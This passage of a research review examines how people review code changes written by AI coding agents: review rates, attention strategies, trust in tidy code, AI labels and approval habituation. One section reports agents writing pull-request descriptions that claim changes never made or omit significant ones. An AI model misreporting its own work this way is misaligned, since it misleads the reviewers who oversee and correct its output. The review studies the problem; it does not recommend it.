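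In the study of file order described earlier, each added file lowered the odds of a comment on any given file by 8.7%, so ten more files multiply the odds by 0.913¹⁰, or about 0.40. If the pattern holds for agent-written changes, a file with a 30% chance of a comment in a small change (odds of 0.43) would have about a 15% chance (odds of 0.17) with ten more files in the change. But agents and people changed the same median number of files in both comparisons within the same repositories, so the calculation predicts no difference between their typical changes.

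The extra tests that agents write may be a bigger concern, because they add code where reviewers tend to look least. Nobody has measured how many bugs reviewers miss as a result.

In a small experiment on JPacman, reviewers found no more defects when a change with mixed purposes was split into separate changes. This result gives no reason to expect reviewers to miss more bugs in agents' changes, even if agents mixed purposes three times as often as people do.

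Growth is clearest in the volume of changes, but none of the experiments tested the effect of volume. The nearest evidence is the decline between the first and second large reviews in the experiment by Baum and colleagues, but a queue of twenty short reviews may tire people differently from two long ones. In the *Level Up!* survey, 47% said it had become more common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said it had become less common.

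### Who reviews agent-written changes

Many agent-written changes have no recorded review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined the 33,596 pull requests from AIDev's more popular projects. They found no review activity on 61.4%, and only AI reviewers had commented on another 22.7%. People took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

Comparison with human pull requests in the same repositories shows much less neglect specific to agents' work than those figures suggest.

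| In the same repositories | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Pull requests in which a person took part | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed pull requests with only human reviewers | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Reviewed pull requests with only AI reviewers | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| People's comments that steered an agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

People took part equally often in agent-written and human-written pull requests, so the low overall figure comes largely from the kind of repository in which agents work. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions, such as telling Copilot to fix a formatting error. Excluding these and commands to other automated tools, there were about 0.43 comments from people per agent-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one. These counts still include comments such as "thanks"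 and "looks good to me", so neither measures careful reading.

Steering an agent can also be a form of review. A person who tells the agent to correct the limits of a loop has probably read the loop. If instructions to agents count as review comments, the gap narrows, with averages of 0.60 and 0.75. Duma and colleagues did not account for the size or difficulty of the changes.

AI reviewers may not fill the gap. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* found that bots' comments on agent-written changes were generally clear and concise but only moderately relevant to the code.

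Projects also merge some agent-written changes very quickly. Russo found that 9.6% of agent-written pull requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones in the same repositories. The person who launched the agent may still have read the code before opening the pull request. Project owners or members launched 43.8% of the agent-written pull requests and wrote 27.8% of the human ones. Some tools now let developers review a change inside their conversation with the agent, which leaves no trace in the pull request.

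Whether an agent-written change gets reviewed depends on its type. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some pull requests without review. For agent-written changes, the share merged without review was 69% for tests, 41% for refactorings and 25% for bug fixes. For human changes, it was between 8% and 14% for every type. The paper suggests that projects choose which agent-written changes to review based on perceived risk. That would be sensible for many changes, but a wrong test can hide a bug in production code, so tests may be riskier than they look.

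### How developers ration their attention

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* asked developers what they now do more of to cope with the load, and which two of the strategies they used were most helpful. The researchers used these choices to estimate the probability that each of the eight strategies would rank first. If all were equally helpful, each would score 12.5%.

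| Strategy | Applies within or between pull requests | Used by | Probability of ranking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on selected things in a change | Within | 57% | 16% |
| Set aside more time for review | Between | 34% | 16% |
| Review a smaller part of the codebase | Between | 30% | 15% |
| Judge the risk to decide how much attention to give | Within | 36% | 13% |
| Sort the queue by importance or by where one can add most | Between | 40% | 11% |
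| Decide at the start whether to review in depth, wait or skip | Between | 41% | 10% |
| Leave out comments on minor issues | Within | 38% | 10% |
| Do related reviews together | Within | 21% | 9% |

The ranking of strategies is only approximate, because the 95% intervals for the first (12% to 20%) and the last (5% to 13%) overlap slightly. It is also based on what developers found helpful, which may mean that the strategies helped them get through the queue rather than miss fewer bugs.

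The experiments support some of the strategies better than others. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, longer reviews went with more defects found. This favours setting aside more time, although only a third of respondents do so. Reviewing a smaller part of the codebase should let people chunk more of what they read. Concentrating on selected parts is riskier. One interviewee said, "I need to pick what I'll focus on", but a reviewer who picks the method in the jEdit change and skips the call can't notice the swapped arguments.

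If 38% of developers leave out minor comments more often than they used to, the number of comments on a file can fall while the attention it gets stays the same. Studies that compare comment counts from before and after agents arrived will then exaggerate any decline in attention.

A separate question asked about strategies for teams and workflows. The most popular was expecting authors to review their own change before submitting it, which 27% of respondents put among their two most helpful. Only 11% chose blocking pull requests above a certain size or complexity, but just 18% had used that strategy or seen it used, so most people with experience of it seem to have rated it highly.

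### Which changes reviewers put off

Reviewers can also protect their attention by refusing to review a change in detail until it meets certain conditions. Rahman and colleagues asked the 239 practitioners what they require before they review an agent-written pull request in detail. Two thirds (66.5%) wanted the automated tests to pass first, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19.2% said they apply the same criteria to everyone, and 13.4% review agents' changes last.

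The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review was a vague or generic AI-written description (64.9%). The next most common were missing tests for changed behaviour and a very large change that the author had not split up (51.0% each). Respondents chose from lists, so the percentages depend partly on the options offered. The results still suggest that size puts reviewers off mainly when nobody has made the change easier to read, which an author or agent can often do by splitting it.

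Reviewers express more caution about AI refactorings than some projects seem to apply. When asked about a refactoring that claims to leave behaviour unchanged and passes the automated tests, 52.3% of respondents were likely to accept it without further explanation if a person wrote it, and 19.7% if an AI did. The question about AI always came second and mentioned a human explanation, which probably widened the gap. Yet some projects merge 41% of agents' refactorings without a recorded review, although the people who launched the agents may have already checked them.

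The two most common entry requirements, a detailed description and passing tests, may also filter out less than reviewers hope, because an agent can meet both even if it has misunderstood the task. Fewer than half of the respondents ask for a person who understands the change and will maintain it, which an agent can't supply.

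## Fluent code, trust and repeated approval

Tidy code may reassure reviewers just as passing tests and a detailed description do. According to the fluency hypothesis, reviewers mistake code that is easy to read for code that is correct, and so check it less.

Good presentation could make a bug harder or easier to notice. Suppose an agent submits the faulty leap-year function from earlier, which accepts every year divisible by 4, as one clear line under a comment about the Gregorian calendar. The reviewer reads it and moves on. If the same mistake were spread over fifteen lines of nested conditions, the reviewer would have to trace each branch and might think of 1900 along the way. But the short version also makes it easier to see that nothing handles years divisible by 100.

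This idea is easily confused with two others. Reviewers may treat code differently because they know an AI wrote it, regardless of how the code looks. They may also become less careful after approving many agent-written changes without trouble, which would be habituation, a weakening response to repeated exposure. The remedies differ, since hiding who wrote the code would remove the effect of knowing that an AI wrote it but not the effect of neat code.

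### Bugs in tidy and untidy code

Albayrak and Davenport (2010), in *Impact of Maintainability Defects on Code Inspections*, directly tested how the look of code affects inspection. They gave 88 first-year students about 100 lines of Java with the same six bugs. Some students got a tidy version, and others got one with bad names, bad indentation or both.

| Version | Students | Average bugs found, out of 6 | Average false alarms |
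|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 23 | 2.22 | 5.61 |
| Ten naming faults | 22 | 2.32 | 4.73 |
| Ten indentation faults | 19 | 1.79 | 4.74 |
| Six naming and four indentation faults | 24 | 1.63 | 6.96 |

Bad names made no significant difference to how many bugs students found, but students found about 25% fewer when the indentation was bad (p = 0.042). The fluency hypothesis predicts the opposite, that people find fewer bugs in tidy code.

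The result may not carry over to experienced reviewers. The students had never inspected code before, and the researchers seated them by course section instead of assigning them fully at random. Their checklist also covered names and indentation, so students with an untidy version had more to report. That can't fully explain the result, because students who read the version with ten naming faults had just as many extra items to report and found as many bugs as any other group. More importantly, the students knew they were looking for defects, whereas the hypothesis is mainly about reviewers who see a neat change and never start looking.

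The idea that people trust readable code more has better support. Alarcon, Gamble and colleagues (2017), in *Application of the heuristic-systematic model to computer code trustworthiness*, started from a theory that people judge a message either by examining its content or by using shortcuts, such as who sent it. They varied the readability, organisation and stated source of code and asked professional programmers how trustworthy it was. Readability and source both affected the ratings, and a second study, conducted online, largely replicated this. But in the second study, none of the three factors had a significant overall effect on how long people spent on the code, so greater trust didn't reliably mean less time spent reading it.

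Eye-tracking results are harder to interpret. In *Effects of Coding Norm Violations on Visual Effort*, programmers made more fixations after the researchers introduced problems with a Java file's readability, organisation and source. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* describes an experiment by Park and colleagues in which people had shorter fixations on code with less nesting. Both results fit the idea that people check neat code less, but they would also occur if neat code took less effort to read.

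The hypothesis lacks direct evidence. A proper test would put the same bug into ordinary code and into highly polished code, give both to experienced reviewers who don't know there is a bug, and count how many find it in each version.

### Descriptions and the code they describe

Agents also write the descriptions that reviewers read before the code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for mismatches between descriptions and code in 23,247 agent-written pull requests. Their program checked whether the description's length suited the amount of code changed, whether the change included the kinds of file the description mentioned, and whether the wording suited the type of task. It flagged 406 pull requests (1.7%).

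That percentage is a rough estimate. In a sample of 600 that the researchers labelled by hand, about a quarter of the flagged pull requests were false alarms, and the program missed 45% of the clearly mismatched ones. The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type. The most common problem, in 45.4%, was a claim about changes that the agent never made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or boilerplate.

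Projects accepted only 28.3% of the flagged pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Much of this gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which opened 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests and had only 8 of them accepted. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates work out at 62% and 82%. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Many of the flagged pull requests were therefore probably unfinished drafts, which would hardly mislead anyone who opened the files.

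A description that is right about everything except one case is more dangerous. If an agent wrote that its function "correctly identifies leap years" when it got 1900 wrong, the description would still pass all three of the program's checks. Ogenrwot and Businge found that agents' descriptions were generally close in meaning to their code changes, but that measure would also miss the error, because the description is equally close in meaning to a function that gets 1900 right and to one that gets it wrong.

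*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* recommends training agents to explain a change as a whole instead of stringing together their commit messages. This would help reviewers understand what a change is for, but it could also make a wrong description more convincing.

### Code labelled as written by AI

To isolate the effect of labelling code as AI-generated, researchers have to show people the same code with and without the label. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 32 practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the original code before ChatGPT and Copilot existed. The researchers planted faults in it and labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, rotating the labels so that each passage was labelled for some participants and not for others.

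Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The difference was negligible for very short passages but reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a 25-line passage. The length of their saccades, the jumps between fixations, didn't change. The researchers treat short saccades as a sign of thorough reading and conclude that participants took more time without being more thorough. This seems too strong, because someone who reads a line three times has checked it more than someone who reads it once, even if their eyes jump equally far. The researchers didn't score whether participants found the planted faults, which would have been a better test.

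The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Some went back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched. Part of the extra time may therefore come from this comparison rather than from distrust of AI.

Twenty participants said they reviewed all code in the same way, but the other 12 changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected few logical errors from it and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on logic. This difference in focus could matter more than the time they spent reviewing. In *Prioritizing Tasks in Code Repair*, Jessup, Alarcon and colleagues (2019) asked 45 programmers to repair a program. Those told to prioritise one aspect of the code did better on it but worse on others. The evidence is limited, because the researchers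 recruited the groups one after another and excluded more than half of those who signed up. Still, a reviewer who reads the leap-year function only for style may miss its bug however long they look.

Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, recorded reviewers' decisions as well as their gaze. They asked 37 students to accept or reject 60 real pull requests while inside a brain scanner. The changes averaged fewer than three lines, and the students had 25 seconds for each. Before each change, they saw a picture of its supposed author, which was a woman, a man or a computer. Different students saw the same change attributed to different authors.

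| Supposed author | Accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 84.4% | 20.8 seconds |
| Man | 79.7% | 21.7 seconds |
| Machine | 78.0% | 21.7 seconds |

The acceptance rates differed significantly across the three labels (p < 0.05), and Huang and colleagues conclude that people are biased against machines. But most of the difference comes from the higher rate for women. The gap between men and machines is less than two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Comparing machines with both human groups combined, using the published rates, gives a p-value of about 0.05.

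The students' comments afterwards were more clearly negative. They made 23 remarks that the changes attributed to the machine were worse and 8 that they were better, although people had written all the changes. The brain scans don't help explain this, because the researchers used them to compare how male and female reviewers responded to code by men and women, not how they responded to code attributed to machines.

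Two smaller experiments suggest that labelling who wrote a patch can change where reviewers look without changing whether they accept it. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, had ten students review six patches, three labelled as human work and three as the work of an automated repair tool. Students looked more at the production code when a patch was labelled as human work and more at the tests when it was labelled as the tool's. Accuracy, time and acceptance didn't differ significantly between the two labels, but with only ten students, the experiment could have missed even large differences.

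*An Eye for Trust* labeled patches as the work of either a senior developer at $100 an hour or a less experienced one at $40. The 37 students accepted 54% of the senior developer's patches and 57% of the other's, and spent about seven minutes on each, though they looked at different parts of the code depending on the label. A high-priority label had more effect, lengthening the average review from 406 to 449 seconds. These results call for some caution because one passage in the paper describes a different experiment involving Copilot.

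None of these labels made people spend less time on code from a machine than on code from a man or an unlabelled source. People may be less careful when they work directly with a helpful AI assistant. Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, cite a study by Welter and others in which developers accepted an AI's suggestions with less scrutiny than a human partner's. A label, however, may prompt people to check code more carefully. The same paper also cites an experiment by Tang and others in which people who knew that code came from an AI checked and repaired it better, but had a higher workload.

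Burelli and colleagues found signs that students were less mentally engaged when they wrote code with AI. One sign was in their brain activity, but only during the first task, and another was in their blinking, but only during the second. Since the students were writing code, the results provide little evidence about reviewing it.

### Approval rates as reviewers gain experience

Laboratory sessions are too short to show whether months of working with agents make reviewers less careful, so Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied project records in *Habituation at the Gate*. Their data covered 11,429 reviews submitted over about seven months in 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. The researchers divided the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience at the time.

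| Measure | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in these comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The best-known result, a rise of 14.5 percentage points in approvals, comes from comparing the two ends of the range. Approvals rose less between the first and second halves of each reviewer's history, from 30.1% to 36.8%, but the difference was still highly significant. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change.

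The increase was clear only for Copilot, at 9.1 points. For Devin, Codex and Cursor, the 95% intervals included no change, though these tools had fewer reviewers to study.

Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, mainly because comments fell by 22% as approvals rose. They argue that reviewers who had good reasons to trust agents more would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely. But fewer comments may not mean less inspection, since a reviewer can read every line of a sound change and approve it without commenting.

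The rise in approvals could account for nearly all of the fall in comments. The share of reviews that were not approvals fell from 72.1% to 57.6%. If approvals never included comments on particular lines, and other reviews averaged the same number throughout, this change would have lowered the average number of comments from 1.01 to about 0.81. The actual figure was 0.79. The calculation is only approximate because some approvals do include comments, but it shows that the two trends are not independent signs of carelessness. For the same reason, we would expect reviewers whose approvals rose most to cut their comments most, as they tended to do.

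### Better agents or less careful reviewers

The agents may just have improved. All four received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality over time. They point out that the typical size of a pull request stayed the same, but quality can improve without a change in size.

They also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date, and found that experience predicted approval while the date hardly mattered. The two effects are difficult to separate for one person, because each new review adds experience and also comes at a later date. The typical reviewer in the study had only 17 reviews, too few to separate them reliably.

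The comparison with human-written pull requests is more informative. In the same projects, approvals of agents' work rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approvals of human work fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers were therefore not becoming more lenient with everyone. But the same pattern would appear if agents improved, or if people gave agents more of the routine work and kept the difficult changes for themselves.

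Reviewers may also have learned which changes are most worth checking. Someone who has seen an agent handle fifty renamings correctly can reasonably skim the next one and spend the time checking a loop's limits instead. People can also learn to give agents clearer tasks. That would raise the approval rate even if every pull request eventually got approved, because the rate is the share of reviews that approve. If a pull request needs one round of comments before its approval instead of two, its rate rises from 33% to 50%.

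Some evidence suggests that the cause lies partly with the reviewers. Among people who had reviewed several agents' work, approvals rose by 8.7 to 9.8 points for each of Codex, Copilot and Devin. If only one agent had improved, its approvals should have risen more than the others'. But all the agents could have improved at once, and the comparison covers only 75 reviewer-agent pairs.

The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this does not help in choosing between the explanations. The wait starts when the pull request is opened, so it mostly measures how long the change sat in a queue.

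Evidence is missing on what share of bugs reviewers overlook. An experiment could give reviewers a long series of agent-written changes that are all correct except for one seeded defect, placed early for some reviewers and late for others. If fewer reviewers found the late defect, the researchers would still have to separate habituation from fatigue, for instance by spreading the reviews over several weeks.

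Yu and colleagues recommend that teams rotate reviewers and have someone else inspect changes from long runs of approvals. A team could learn more by randomly sampling changes from a reviewer's early and late work and having a second person, who hasn't seen the reviewer's comments, check the versions the reviewer first saw. If the first reviewer missed a larger share of the known bugs in the later changes, that would be a reason for concern even if the agent's code had improved.
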